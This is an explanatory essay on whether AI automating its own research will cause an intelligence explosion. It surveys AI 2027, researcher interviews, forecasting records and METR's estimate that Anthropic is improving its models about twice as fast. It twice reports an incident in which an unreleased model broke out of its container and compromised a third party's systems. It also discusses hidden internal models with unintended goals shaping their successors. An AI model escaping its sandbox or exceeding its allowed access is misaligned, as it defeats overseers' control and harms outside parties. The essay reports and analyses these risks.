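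MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of the argument that only alignment needs attention now. According to that argument, a superintelligent AI that shares people's aims can solve the other problems, which won't matter if people fail to build one. If AI will soon be much better at finding drugs, for example, investing heavily in searching for them by hand would achieve little. They think most work on very advanced nanotechnology can wait too.

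Other preparations can't wait for more capable AI, in their view, because the danger may come before that AI can help. A political leader or company could use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then own any more capable AI built later. Acting early also matters because precedents last a long time. Governments are likely to make major new agreements about outer space around 2027, and the last significant space treaty has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

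Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to share the benefits if they build superintelligence first. A guaranteed 20% of an enormous gain is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of it, because the first fifth would already meet most of its needs. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. They admit that making the promise binding is very hard.

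They also suggest more modest steps. Governments could let civil servants who handle sensitive work use the best models, which many currently can't. Developers could decide in advance what an AI should do if a president's order may conflict with the constitution. Governments and companies could also agree on a warning sign, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, so that a series of small advances doesn't go unanswered. Most of these steps are cheap and would be useful even if AI progressed slowly, so a government could take them without believing that a century of progress will happen within a decade.

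### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known illustration of the argument is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and several colleagues published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had earlier written "What 2026 Looks Like", a set of predictions that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described as "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" if read as a history of the years since. After he wrote those predictions, OpenAI hired him. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

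The scenario follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. At the start of 2027, its AI carries out research tasks under human direction. The AI then does open-ended research on its own with thousands of chips, and finally improves itself faster than people can follow. The story has two endings, a choice Lifland discussed in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing against a Chinese rival and its AI eventually kills humanity. In the other, the company slows down and keeps control of its AI, which leaves a small group with immense power.

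The authors have since changed their dates in both directions. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and to reach superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo said progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that the authors' forecasts had been later than 2027 even when they published it. A few months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

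The August edition, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), includes a simple way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. Kokotajlo thinks that AI currently makes coding at the leading companies twice as fast as unaided work, a gain of 100%. He estimates that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast, a gain of 1,900%. Going from 100% to 1,900% takes just over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028. The result depends heavily on the five-month doubling time, which he drew partly from staff surveys and colleagues' impressions. If the gain doubled every ten months instead, the date would move to early 2030.

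The authors also judged that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They thought their description of coding automation in early 2026 was accurate, but they had wrongly expected the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by the middle of that year and had overestimated how prominent AI would become in public opinion. This record shows that they could foresee some of the approach to automated research, but not whether the explosive growth that follows in the scenario will happen. They now forecast somewhat slower growth in that period, because a developer needs time to retrain its models before it can benefit from new methods.

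### What researchers told interviewers

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of the 25 researchers interviewed identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at a frontier developer, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits.

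Most of the researchers interviewed had broad concerns rather than one particular disaster in mind. In 18 interviews, researchers worried that automation would amplify every other risk from AI. In 17, they feared "adaptation lag", the study's term for AI developing faster than people can understand or control it. That fear is close to the fifth step of the argument.

Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth, for reasons including limited compute, limited data and the difficulty of telling good ideas from bad ones. Since 20 of the 25 researchers ranked the risk among the most severe, at least 11 must have done so while also expressing such doubts. These views are consistent, because progress could outpace regulators without becoming explosive. One researcher at a frontier developer objected to an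 "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected the change to be much more gradual.

Academics were more sceptical than company researchers, and the interviewees offered several explanations. Company researchers have watched models overcome one supposed obstacle after another. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics said that colleagues who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being seen as cranks.

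The 25 interviewees do not represent AI researchers in general. Six out of seven people invited did not take part. Field and colleagues found many of those who did through papers and workshops on self-improvement or through contacts in a safety research programme, which also funded the study. Claude classified the transcripts for the charts, including the one showing how seriously each person took this risk. The interviews are better evidence of why some well-placed researchers are worried than of how many are.

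### Progress behind closed doors

Governments and the public can respond only to what they know about. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued that the most advanced systems will exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. Keeping a model internal saves scarce research talent and shields the model from competitors and outside oversight. A model with unintended goals could then influence how its successors are built, or a company could accumulate great power, before anyone outside noticed.

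The gap between developers' internal models and public ones matters more when progress is faster. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4. The public knew only weaker models during that time, but the difference was limited. If progress ran ten times faster, a six-month delay would contain five years of progress at the old rate. Regulators who studied the public models would be writing rules for systems that developers had long since replaced.

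Field and colleagues asked what companies would do with models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release and six gave a mixed answer. According to the paper's abstract, a larger share, 17 of 25, expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such models for themselves. The paper does not explain the difference.

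In ten interviews, researchers said that compute used to serve customers is not available for research. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. But in another ten interviews, researchers said that developers depend on revenue and investors, which pushes them to release what they have. A company could earn revenue and still keep more compute for research by selling a smaller model trained to imitate its best one. The public would then have a useful product but learn little about the strongest system.

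A model used only inside a company can still put outsiders at risk. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its container, the restricted software environment in which it ran, and compromised a third party's systems before anyone outside the company had a chance to test it.

### A lead that others could not close

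Six of the 25 interviewees feared that the first company or country to automate AI research would pull ahead of everyone else. Under ordinary growth, a small head start stays small. If two economies both double every ten years and one is a year ahead, the leader remains about 7% larger.

When growth accelerates, the same head start becomes more valuable over time. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with an economy whose size at time t is e to the power t². If two economies follow this path and one is a unit of time ahead, the leader's size is e to the power (t + 1)², which is larger by a factor of e to the power 2t + 1. That factor is about 20 when t is 1 and about 150 when t is 2.

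The example leaves out copying, which has kept AI developers close together so far. Interviewees said rivals could catch up through staff changing jobs, espionage and independent discovery. In August the AI Futures Project cited an analysis that put China's best models about four months behind, though the project suspected the true gap was larger. A lead of a few months would become decisive only if automated research widened it faster than rivals could copy the results.

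A decisive lead would matter politically as well as commercially. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to carry out an order. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that AI systems that always obey could replace many of these people, which would remove an old check on power. This could happen even if alignment succeeded, because an AI that reliably follows instructions would also follow a dictator's.

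### Pachocki's warning

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also fears an extreme concentration of power. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that a few people with a large computer will be able to do what would now take thousands of experts. The title refers to how training produces a system that nobody fully understands. He therefore thinks people cannot assume that AI will hold human principles or apply them to new situations as a person would.

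Based on internal results, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, strongly expects that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He is concerned that "no one is prepared" for the consequences. His access to evidence that outsiders have not seen is a reason to take his forecast seriously. But he does not describe the results, so nobody outside OpenAI can judge how well they support the forecast.

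Pachocki thinks the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is to defend against cyberattacks. He expects AI agents to become able to break into all but the most secure computer systems, and thinks defenders have only a short time to use the best models to protect critical ones. Slowing AI development could therefore create its own risk by delaying these defences. Even so, he wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

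Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published the essay the same weekend as its account of how AI was speeding up its own research. Pachocki explained that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. If its competitors reason the same way, each could keep accelerating even if all would prefer to slow down.

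## The case that progress will stay manageable

People expect progress to stay manageable for different reasons, and few of them think AI will soon stop improving. Some expect its abilities to rise fast but think society will change only as quickly as its institutions do. Others think AI adds only modestly to its own development, because much of each gain is lost before it improves the next model. Critics of the AI companies doubt the warnings because they come from businesses with products to sell. A person can hold one of these views and reject the others, so each needs its own reply.

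### From a new model to a changed society

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the first view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They predict that AI will likewise transform the economy over decades, and that people can keep control of it without drastic new policies. They describe this as the median outcome and do not assign probabilities to it.

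The argument divides the path from a better model to a different society into steps, each with its own speed limit. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and extends what AI can do. Innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is the decision to use one. Large effects come only once use has spread through the economy. In an example from Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, the language model is the method, an AI code editor is the product, and people who make simple apps with the editor are early adopters. The last step is "extreme personalization", which presumably means that people have software made for them instead of buying it.

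Suppose a model learns to read X-rays better than any radiologist. A hospital still has to buy a product built on it, test it on its own patients, settle who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff. Even if the next model is twice as good, almost none of this goes faster. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* adds that people who forecast that society will transform very rapidly are assuming that the whole economy improves itself, not just the models, and that every physical and human constraint disappears.

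Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, when they announced a non-profit to study these bottlenecks. They criticise both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who treat the obstacles as permanent. In medicine, where clinical trials delay new drugs, they ask whether computer simulation could replace some of the testing and how regulators could change. If such reforms succeeded, their programme would have weakened one of the bottlenecks they describe, and AI would change society faster.

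They also concede that capabilities will probably keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to put its measurement first on their research agenda. The 2025 essay had rejected a "fast takeoff" and dismissed any need to look beyond it. Their remaining doubt concerns a "growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models. If agents start to pass, this reason for expecting slow AI research would no longer hold, though the argument that institutions change slowly still would.

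### Harm that does not wait for adoption

Slow adoption delays only the effects that depend on adoption. AI cannot replace most accountants until most accounting firms use it, but a criminal group needs only one capable model to attack a hospital's computers. The OpenAI model that broke out of its container in July 2026 had not been released to customers.

Frontier developers may also adopt AI tools for their own research very quickly, because they build the tools, employ the people who use them and can start using them the same day. Anthropic says the share of its research that Claude led rose from about 1% to 26% within half a year, far faster than a hospital could have changed its work. Developers might also not share the resulting models. In 12 of the 25 interviews that Field and colleagues conducted, researchers expected companies to hold back models that speed up AI research to keep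 an advantage over competitors.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to their comparison of AI with earlier inventions. It argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this does not show AI will keep following the same pattern as electricity. The objection is fair, but it only removes a reason for confidence and does not show that the later effects will be sudden.

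Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society resilient, so that it can withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them, rather than relying on slow adoption to prevent disasters. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that still work when somebody has a dangerous model. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But the same institutions they describe as slow would have to build this resilience. Hospitals that take years to adopt a diagnostic tool may also take years to secure their networks. The position is therefore more reassuring about jobs and economic change than about attacks that a small group could carry out.

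### Gains that leak away

A second group of sceptics disputes the acceleration itself. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that the growing share of code written by AI shows a helpful technology, not "a great leap". *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), from the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, a teaching company, collected similar reactions. Arun Rao of UCLA expected "a longer journey" than Anthropic does, and Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the start-up Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and compute. Many others stressed that an agent that does what an engineer asks is still far from a system that runs the whole project.

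*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) gives the most developed version of this case. Nathan Lambert, who writes about training language models, thinks recursive self-improvement needs three conditions. Models must be able to keep producing new models, each generation must improve by more than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it runs. He expects models to become central to AI development but thinks friction will keep all three conditions from holding.

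One source of friction is that agents do best with a single number to improve. For example, an agent can now run experiments by itself to lower a small model's loss, but a model with a lower loss may be no more useful to the people who work with it. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which requires watching many measures at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in doing so without damaging the model's other abilities.

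Only a small share of the improvements an AI agent finds may help build the next model. Suppose an agent finds 100 changes that improve a small model. If half of them still help at full size, half of those work alongside the team's other changes, and half of those make the model better at AI research, only 12 or 13 contribute to the next round. But this alone would not prevent acceleration. If the next model found 200 changes and the same share carried over, 25 would contribute. Progress slows only if that share shrinks or good changes become harder to find.

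Lambert thinks the losses grow, because more agents and more compute bring more repetition. Salvaggio (2026) gives a possible reason in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Many agents running at once are usually copies of one trained model, so they tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares the result to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

Lambert's historical evidence is weaker. He quotes Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen cited a study in which patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. But patent counts depend on law and business habits as well as on invention, and a trivial invention counts as much as a great one. The data also come from a period when the inventors themselves were not rapidly improving.

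Recent tests fit the sceptics' view that AI is still far from improving itself. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on 45 research tasks. The best model closed 29.7% of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. A perfect score may be impossible on some tasks, so these percentages don't measure how close models are to self-improvement, and one round of testing cannot show how fast they are approaching it.

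Others doubt that the process could sustain itself even with full automation. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows mathematically that growth cannot run away towards infinity unless the time each round takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

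Even if these sceptics are right, progress may still be hard to manage. Lambert expects "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years, and Naam expects faster progress than in almost any other technology. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice. He expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most respects soon, with or without an intelligence explosion. Steady progress could give governments more warning than a sudden jump, but it could still be too fast for them to keep up with.

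### People and AI improving each other

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Meta researchers Weston and Foerster (2025) propose that developers build AI specifically to do research with people, instead of trying to remove people from AI research. Developers would create tests of how well a model collaborates, from choosing a problem to analysing errors, and then train models to do better on those tests. People would improve the AI while it helped them become better researchers.

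Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster argue that having people and AI do research together would be faster than pursuing full autonomy, because the two are currently good at different things. Major advances have often needed both new data and a new method, as when the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and the AlexNet neural network transformed image recognition. Researchers reached such advances only after many dead ends, and a good AI collaborator could help them get there sooner. Weston and Foerster think collaboration would also be safer, because people could correct the direction at each step, while a fully autonomous system might pursue a definition of success that left out human needs. They also want researchers to publish their results openly where the risks allow, so that less progress is hidden inside companies.

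Their paper argues for a research direction and reports no experiment comparing the two approaches. Researchers could run one by giving the same problems and compute to three groups: people with collaborative AI, people with ordinary coding agents, and agents alone. The outcome might change over time. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, which would leave people with less to add. A company that kept people involved for safety might then fall behind one that did not. A professor interviewed by Field and colleagues predicted that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

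Weston and Foerster also accept that co-improvement, if it succeeds, would probably end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. They propose a way to get there with people still involved. This gives people more chances to notice and correct mistakes along the way, but it is no reason to think that the last stage would be slow.

### Warnings from companies with something to sell

A company that warns its product may soon build its own successor is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily capable. The warning can also attract researchers who want to work on the most important problem and persuade governments to write rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech wrote that the big companies were all joining the "hype train". The linguist Emily Bender traces the habit to the start of the field. She writes in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)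 that the term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in a 1955 funding proposal, where it already served as marketing, and that the planned work included "self-improvement" by machines.

The timing gives the suspicion some support. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* on 4 June 2026. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing the week before, and had recently overtaken OpenAI with a valuation of $965 billion. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Salvaggio says the company commissioned, appeared on 5 November. The listing was due on 18 November, at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

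The timing of Anthropic's publications is weak evidence of hype, because the company spent much of 2026 raising money or preparing to list, and almost anything it published would have fallen near some financial event. A better test is whether a company also publishes findings that don't help it. Anthropic said its eightfold increase in code overstated the productivity gain, and OpenAI reported that its agents finished only a quarter of some coding tasks without help. A company interested only in hype would have left these out. Anthropic also gave up sales by keeping Mythos from the public, though calling a model too dangerous to sell is also good advertising.

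Warnings from individual employees are harder to explain as marketing. *Big AI to humanity* (Butterick, 2026) links to a report about an Anthropic researcher who quit in September with a public warning against self-improving AI. A resignation like that could hurt a company two months before its listing. It suggests that at least some insiders believe their warnings, though their forecasts could still be wrong.

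Anthropic's record on commitments that require sacrifice is mixed. In February 2026, it dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors continued. In June, the company supported a pause only if several leading developers in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Giansiracusa did not think this was "a genuine call to slow down". The two positions are consistent if Anthropic believes that only a joint pause would work, but neither has required it to give up much so far.

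David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning it used safety to win rules that would slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects this. A joint pause would bind Anthropic too, but it would preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead when it began. The details of a proposed rule would therefore be better evidence of Anthropic's motives than its general support for regulation. A rule requiring outside inspection of Anthropic's own models, for instance, would do little to give it an advantage.

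Sincerity and self-interest can also coexist. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton business school saw in Anthropic's report "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". Sceptics have motives too. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and its author admits to wanting the same. Such motives are a good reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check, but they don't determine whether a forecast is correct. Good described an intelligence explosion decades before companies began selling language models.

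### What forecasters expected

Forecasts from people outside the companies avoid part of this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports what they said in April and May about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

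The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, they gave a 50% chance of it happening by 2050 and a 25% chance by 2039, which implies overall chances of roughly 40% and 20%. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047.

These dates are less reassuring than they sound because the question sets a very high bar. An AI could transform AI research while still failing at law or accountancy, so the forecasts are little help in predicting when AI research will be automated. Panellists also had to predict what the panel will think, which is an awkward way to ask about AI. The institute revised an earlier report after readers found an error involving a question framed this way, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

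The panel comes closer to Narayanan and Kapoor on AI's importance, but only partly agrees with them. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, a "technology of the century". They gave a combined 35% chance that it would matter more, on the scale of agriculture or even the rise of humans.

The panel has also underestimated near-term progress. Experts and superforecasters expected the best model to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a result of three hours and six minutes.

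That error was typical. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and he found that his own forecasts had also been too slow.

| Forecast | What happened |
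|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2024: AI solves a major open mathematics problem around 2054 | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |

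Company leaders' forecasts were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that developments they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months, which counts against the idea that their forecasts are mere marketing. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to show a worse record, since four of the five prominent predictions it had settled by September were wrong, including ones by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. But five predictions are a tiny sample, and a strict deadline counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a miss. For example, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code by May 2026.

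Past underestimates of AI progress do not prove that current forecasts are still too slow. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions from 2022, which covered other risks as well as AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI 2027, the boldest forecast, had predicted faster progress than occurred.

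Two of the tests in the table have answers that a computer can check, and Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to advance fastest on tasks of this kind. Most forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. His results therefore undermine the argument that slow progress in capabilities is a reason for reassurance, but they fit the view that institutions determine how fast AI changes the wider economy.

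In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier, away from the panel's distant dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance before 2029. The forecasts changed mainly because of METR's new estimate of how much AI has sped up progress at Anthropic. Both this forecast and the panel's could be right if AI took over AI research in 2027 but needed decades to master every other profession at a reasonable cost.

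## How much faster is AI research today?

The METR estimate that moved those forecasts addresses a dispute that the companies' own figures don't settle, over whether the models themselves now improve faster and how much of any increase AI has caused. The companies' code output and the hours their agents run have both risen sharply, but a company could write eight times as much code and still find good ideas at the old rate.

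### From a faster task to a better model

People use "speed-up" to mean three things. A task speed-up is the time AI saves on one piece of work, such as fixing a bug. Researcher uplift is the increase in useful work a person gets done across their whole job. The pace of progress is how quickly new models become more capable. A very large task speed-up can lead to only a small increase in the pace of progress.

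Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them writing code. An agent makes the coding ten times faster, so it takes 1.6 hours. The other 24 hours, spent on reading, planning, meetings and interpreting results, stay the same. A week's work now takes 25.6 hours, so the researcher gets about 1.6 times as much done. Even if the coding took no time, the researcher would get only about 1.7 times as much done. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic also applies to organisations, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go.

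AI progress speeds up less than researchers' output does, partly because finding better methods takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' time. In a simple economic model where both matter equally and compute stays fixed, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of researchers' output, so 1.6 times the output means discovery is about 25% faster. Models also improve because developers train them with more compute, and faster researchers don't change that. If methods and training compute each accounted for half of past progress, discovering methods 25% faster raises the overall pace by about 12%.

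In this example, coding that is ten times faster makes models improve 1.12 times as fast. Real agents also help with reading and analysis, and researchers can switch to projects that need a lot of code, so the true effect could be much larger. Working out the pace of progress from a task speed-up requires knowing how much of the job AI speeds up and how heavily progress depends on compute.

### Faster tasks

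METR directly measured how AI affected task speed in a 2025 randomized trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real issues in large codebases they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI on each issue. Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, according to METR's page for the audience of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel.

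The developers used the tools of early 2025, which were far weaker than current agents, and they knew their code so well that they needed less help than most programmers. The 19% figure is therefore a poor guide to the effect of AI today. The trial still shows that self-reports can be wrong, because the developers thought AI was making them faster.

METR has kept collecting data on developers, which its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists as part of its effort to assess how much AI accelerates AI research. Repeating the trial would now be harder because developers who rely on agents may refuse to do some tasks without them. These are probably the tasks where agents help most, so a trial that excluded them would underestimate the speed-up.

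In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR had expected the gain in speed to be larger than the gain in value. One likely reason is that people use AI most on tasks it does quickly, including some that were not worth doing before.

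Respondents also estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. An increase is plausible, since the models improved a great deal in that time. But the March 2025 estimate covers about the same period as the trial in which AI slowed developers down. The survey covered different people and asked about value instead of time, so both results could be right. The results could also differ because people overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's own staff, who know about this problem, gave lower estimates than other respondents.

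### What Anthropic's researchers estimated

Anthropic's best-known figure for researcher uplift also comes from self-reports. In March 2026 the company polled 130 employees across its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with the model as without any AI. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, so it left out extra work that staff took on because Claude made it easy.

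Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower. It thought many respondents had not considered carefully what the question meant or how their answers might be biased, and it cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate the effect of AI. Anthropic still thought it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff did their core work several times faster than they could have without AI.

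*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shows how strong a claim the fourfold figure is if read literally. It would mean that Anthropic would be equally well off if its staff had no AI but could think, write and hold meetings four times as fast, without tiring. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models helped that much. Amdahl's law gives one reason for doubt: if more than a quarter of a person's job gets no faster with AI, their overall productivity cannot quadruple, however fast the rest becomes.

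A lower figure is easier to defend. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several standard economic models to estimate the researcher uplift implied by Anthropic's eightfold increase in code per engineer. All of them gave an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone. His calculation assumes that a line of code today is as good and as concise as one from before 2025, which is generous, since Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure overstates the gain. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion and that the mathematics had been checked by Claude but not by a second person.

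Anthropic has also used such answers to assess risk. Its February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and part of the evidence was an earlier, separate survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small sample.

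METR also objected to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but a model could create risk long before that point by greatly speeding research up. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report alone, but accepted it because of evidence from after the model's release. METR's own tests had shown that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. The tests are the better evidence, since a company that had automated a field might not disclose it.

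METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and other measures that would show a change earlier. It could check only part of Anthropic's case from public information. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

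### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November 2026, done at Anthropic's invitation, is the best outside evidence so far on the pace of progress. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access to models and free use of them.

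Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's method. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the estimate. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic also gave them its own forecasts for a future model and analyses of how much AI sped up its work, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR called the access unprecedented.

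Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, so it depended heavily on data that Anthropic had collected. METR could look for contradictions in the data and ask staff about them, but it would have had more trouble noticing records that the company never showed it.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that most but not all of the METR staff involved shared this judgment.

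The main published measurement behind the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR fitted one trend to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since then. The later trend rose 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The confidence interval assumes that METR chose the right way to analyse the data. When METR tried other reasonable choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The lowest estimate would mean that hardly anything had changed. The tests also cover a narrow range of abilities. Most have clear answers, and METR is uncertain how well they track ability in messier work. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's models increasingly score near the maximum, which leaves less room to measure further improvement.

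### One jump or a lasting change

Even if the scores are accurate, Mythos's large improvement over earlier models could be a single jump or part of a steeper trend. After a single jump, progress might return to its old pace, while a steeper trend could continue. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models' scores alone could be explained by one jump at Mythos with no change in the trend afterwards, but he argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out.

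The recent trend on METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate of about 15. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew the graph in several ways and found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. By that account, progress did accelerate, but METR's 1.9 includes a gain that may not be repeated. Only a few models cover the period since October 2025, so the data cannot firmly distinguish this account from METR's.

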